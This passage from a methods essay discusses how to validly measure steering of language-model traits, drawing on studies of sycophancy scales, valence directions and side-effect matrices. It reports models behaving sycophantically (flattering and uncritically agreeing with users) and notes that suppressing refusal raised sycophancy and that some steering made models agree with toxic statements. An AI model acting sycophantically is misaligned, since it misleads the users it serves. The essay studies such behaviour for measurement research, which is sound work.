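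Penalising incoherence affects some traits more than others, however. When Robertson and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 27B to show each trait, without steering it, its replies averaged 91.7 for coherence when it was told to be professional, 60.2 for sycophantic and 45.5 for apathetic. The judge probably marks down a reply that brushes the question aside, even if the model is following the prompt exactly. Apathy would then look hard to steer under any method. Comparing each trait's steered score with its own prompted score would reduce this bias. Another option is to report the judge's scores for behaviour and coherence separately, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does at seven steering strengths.

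### Choosing the strength and layer

Using the same settings for every trait does not make the comparison fair. The strength α multiplies a vector whose length varies between traits, so α = 1 can be a large push for one and a small push for another. The layer where the intervention works best also differs between traits.

Searching for the best setting for each trait avoids this but favors traits with noisier scores. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings for each of two traits, and every setting has a true score of 50. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 for the first trait and 1 for the second, their best results will average about 61 and 52, respectively. The first trait then looks 9 points more steerable only because its scores are noisier. Researchers can prevent this by giving each trait the same number of attempts and measuring the chosen settings again on new prompts.

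Researchers also have to decide how much damage to accept when searching for steering settings. Siu and colleagues normally discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, steering became more effective for refusal and hallucination, but its side effects often more than doubled.

### What a score measures

Even if two studies solved all of these problems, their scores would still have to measure the traits they are named for. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea, called construct validity, in 1955. They treated validation as ongoing testing rather than a one-time certification, according to *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026).

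In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists their criteria. Different measures of the same trait should correlate strongly (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even ones that share a method (discriminant validity).

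Suppose researchers measure agreement and praise in 40 models, scoring each trait with both a fixed rule and a judge model. If the two measures of agreement correlate at 0.7 and the judge's scores for agreement and praise correlate at 0.4, the judge seems to distinguish the two traits. If the judge's scores for the two traits instead correlate at 0.9, the judge may be rating how pleasant the replies are overall.

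The jingle fallacy is treating two things as one because they share a name. Lin (2026) advises choosing cautious labels to avoid it in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Researchers define sycophancy, for example, in different ways. Vennemeyer and colleagues count sycophantic agreement only when the model repeats a false claim despite knowing the right answer. Siu and colleagues use a benchmark that defines sycophancy as uncritical agreement with the user, and Robertson and colleagues' definition includes praise. Sycophancy could therefore be easy to steer in one study and hard in another without the results conflicting about any behaviour.

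Lin also requires measurement invariance before anyone compares scores between models or between models and people. Roughly, this means that the same level of a trait produces the same score in each group. Small changes to a test can make this doubtful. Lin cites a test about false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Comparing two traits is harder still because they usually have different questions and rubrics, so there is no shared test to check for invariance and no fixed way to convert points of honesty into points of refusal.

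### Validating a measure of sycophancy

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, show how much work it takes to measure even one of these behaviours well. They wrote 30 statements about a chatbot, based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. Across three studies, 877 participants each read a conversation and rated the chatbot on all or some of these statements.

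Factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people rate similarly, reduced the list to eight statements in three groups:

- Uncritical agreement, such as "Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user.
- Obsequiousness, such as "Showed excessive flattery".
- Excitement, such as "Appeared excited to engage with A".

A model with three related factors fitted the third study's ratings significantly better than a model with one. But the second and third studies also found a general factor, which accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61 per cent in the third. So sycophancy has parts that people can tell apart, but those parts tend to occur together.

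The conversations may explain part of this general factor. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Because these instructions changed agreement and flattery together, ratings of the two would tend to correlate even if they were independent in ordinary use. The scale also measures how people perceive replies, so a general factor in the ratings doesn't show that the model has one internal variable for sycophancy.

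To check that the scale measures sycophancy, Rehani and colleagues compared ratings of the sycophantic chatbot and the challenging one, which averaged 4.09 and 2.70 out of 5 in the second study. People who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies. People who rated it as more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Agreement was almost unrelated to trust. An intervention that replaced obsequiousness with excitement could therefore leave the total score unchanged but change the chatbot's effect on users.

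The scale doesn't compare replies with correct answers, so it is suitable for conversations about relationships or moral dilemmas. But a chatbot also scores higher for uncritical agreement when it supports a user who is right.

Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three distinguished the sycophantic chatbot from the challenging one very clearly, and the researchers conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. The results for excitement make that doubtful. The table gives the sycophantic chatbot's average rating minus the challenging one's:

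| Raters | Uncritical agreement | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| People, second study | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| People, third study | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| Language models, range of three | 2.24–2.55 | 1.85–2.21 |

The difference in excitement was a quarter to a third as large as the difference in agreement in people's ratings, but 83 to 90 per cent as large in the language models' ratings. The models may have formed one impression of each chatbot and applied it to every statement, although they also rated many more conversations than the people did. If a steering study used a model like these as its judge, a vector that mainly changed agreement could seem to change excitement almost as much.

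### Validating a direction

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same standards to a valence direction inside a model, where valence means how good or bad an outcome is. Other researchers had proposed a similar direction as a sign of a model's functional welfare, so it matters what the direction measures.

The models moved through a text maze in which a wind carried them to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, the maze text gave the destination three steps ahead. The models could not avoid the wind, so this changed only the information they had beforehand. Li and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector between good and bad outcomes and tested four kinds of validity.

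**Convergent validity.** A direction for valence should work however the maze reports the outcome. Li and colleagues computed it from runs that reported the score change as a number and tested it on runs that reported it in a sentence. They measured the share of its accuracy above guessing that survived:

share retained = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original − 0.5).

In Qwen3 4B, the AUROC fell from 0.670 to 0.648, so the direction kept about 87% of its margin above chance. It kept at least that much in all four original models. Transfer from sentences to numbers was less reliable, with 37% to 88% of the margin kept. The direction also wasn't very accurate to begin with, except in the largest model, where the AUROC was 0.942.

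If the direction measures the valence of the outcome, the earlier announcement shouldn't matter once the model knows the result. But a direction computed from announced outcomes retained only 0.24 to 0.55 on unannounced ones, even though the maze stated the score change as a number in both cases. In Qwen3 4B, replacing the announcement in the transcript with its opposite slightly reversed the difference between good and bad outcomes, while replacing the report of where the model landed removed only 18 per cent of that difference.

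For nomological validity, the direction should also relate to other quantities as valence would. As the announced event approached, the difference between good and bad outcomes grew in three of the four models, which fits anticipation, but shrank in the fourth. The direction also added little to predictions of the model's future score until Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the maze with rewards.

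Causal validity requires that the model depend on the direction when it chooses its moves. Shifting Qwen3 4B's activations along the direction by as much as a bad announcement normally does changed 3.8 per cent of its actions, compared with at most 1 per cent for random directions. The announcement itself changed about 41 per cent. Removing the direction only reduced the difference between the model's behaviour after good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303.

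The direction therefore works well for steering but contributes little to the announcement's normal effect, at least at the places tested. Li and colleagues removed it only at the current decision, so the model could have recovered the information from earlier text. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the announcement's effect by 2 per cent before the model was trained on the maze and by 19 per cent afterwards. But the direction's readings still depended on the announcement.

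These results count against the interpretation that the direction measures only how good the outcome was. They are compatible with a kind of valence that depends on expectations, which would differ between an expected reward and a surprising one. No steering score could support a conclusion this specific. The score also rose with strength, from about 21 per cent of actions changed at three times the natural push to about 50 per cent at six times. Measuring strength in multiples of the natural push gives it a meaning that α = 1 lacks, and researchers could use the same unit for other traits.

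### Effects on other traits

Researchers who measure only the intended trait can mistake a general disturbance for a specific success. Siu and colleagues therefore also measured how each intervention affected other behaviours, using 18 datasets. Suppressing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. It hardly changed their reasoning, but in some cases it made them worse at judging everyday moral questions, by up to 26 per cent.

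Side effects also depended on the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods reduced unsupported factual claims by similar amounts, but one also reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt, while the other increased them. A single success rate for "hallucination" would miss this difference. A single rate for bias would have the same problem in Qwen 2.5 7B, where reducing stereotyped answers sometimes made the model more likely to agree with toxic statements.

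Siu and colleagues summarise side effects as the square root of the average squared change on the other datasets, which ignores the direction of each change. Steering against hallucination moved political views up to 25 per cent to the right in some cases and up to 28 per cent to the left in others, and the formula treats these as nearly the same. A ratio of intended effect to side effects, like the selectivity ratio for sycophancy, can also mislead. One method had ratios above 7 for bias in two models, although it barely reduced the bias.

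A full matrix keeps this information. Each row is a vector, each column is a measured trait, and each cell is the effect of that vector on that trait. Here is an invented example in percentage points:

| Vector | Refusal | Agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement | 6 | 23 | 7 |
| Praise | 8 | 21 | 7 |

If one looks only at each vector's effect on its own trait, agreement seems the most steerable, with 23 points. But the praise vector raises agreement by 21, so agreement may just be easy to disturb. One can correct for this by double centring:

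specific effect = cell − row average − column average + overall average.

This leaves 6 for refusal, 3 for agreement and 1 for praise, so refusal now ranks first. The agreement vector also raises praise exactly as much as the praise vector does, which readers could not see from the three success rates alone.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, built a real matrix of this kind for 16 psychological measures, including extraversion, loneliness and life satisfaction. They gave models the questionnaire answers of 272 Taiwanese students and found a direction for each measure. They steered along each direction and recorded how the models' answers changed on all 16 measures. If the models represent these traits in a human-like way, steering one trait should have the most similar effects on the traits that correlate with it in people.

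In one run with Llama 3.1 8B, the double-centred matrix correlated with the human one at 0.28 (p = 0.009). Another run, with nine directions computed differently, gave 0.14 (p = 0.216), which could easily be chance. Hsu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and the human-like pattern is weak at best. But the design can produce evidence that no single steering score can, because it tests predictions about which other traits should change and which should not.

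Double centring doesn't put the columns on a common scale, so a sensitive judge can still exaggerate the effects on one trait. It also removes any effect that all the traits share. If one variable really did raise refusal, agreement and praise equally, the centred matrix wouldn't show it, so researchers need to examine the original matrix as well.
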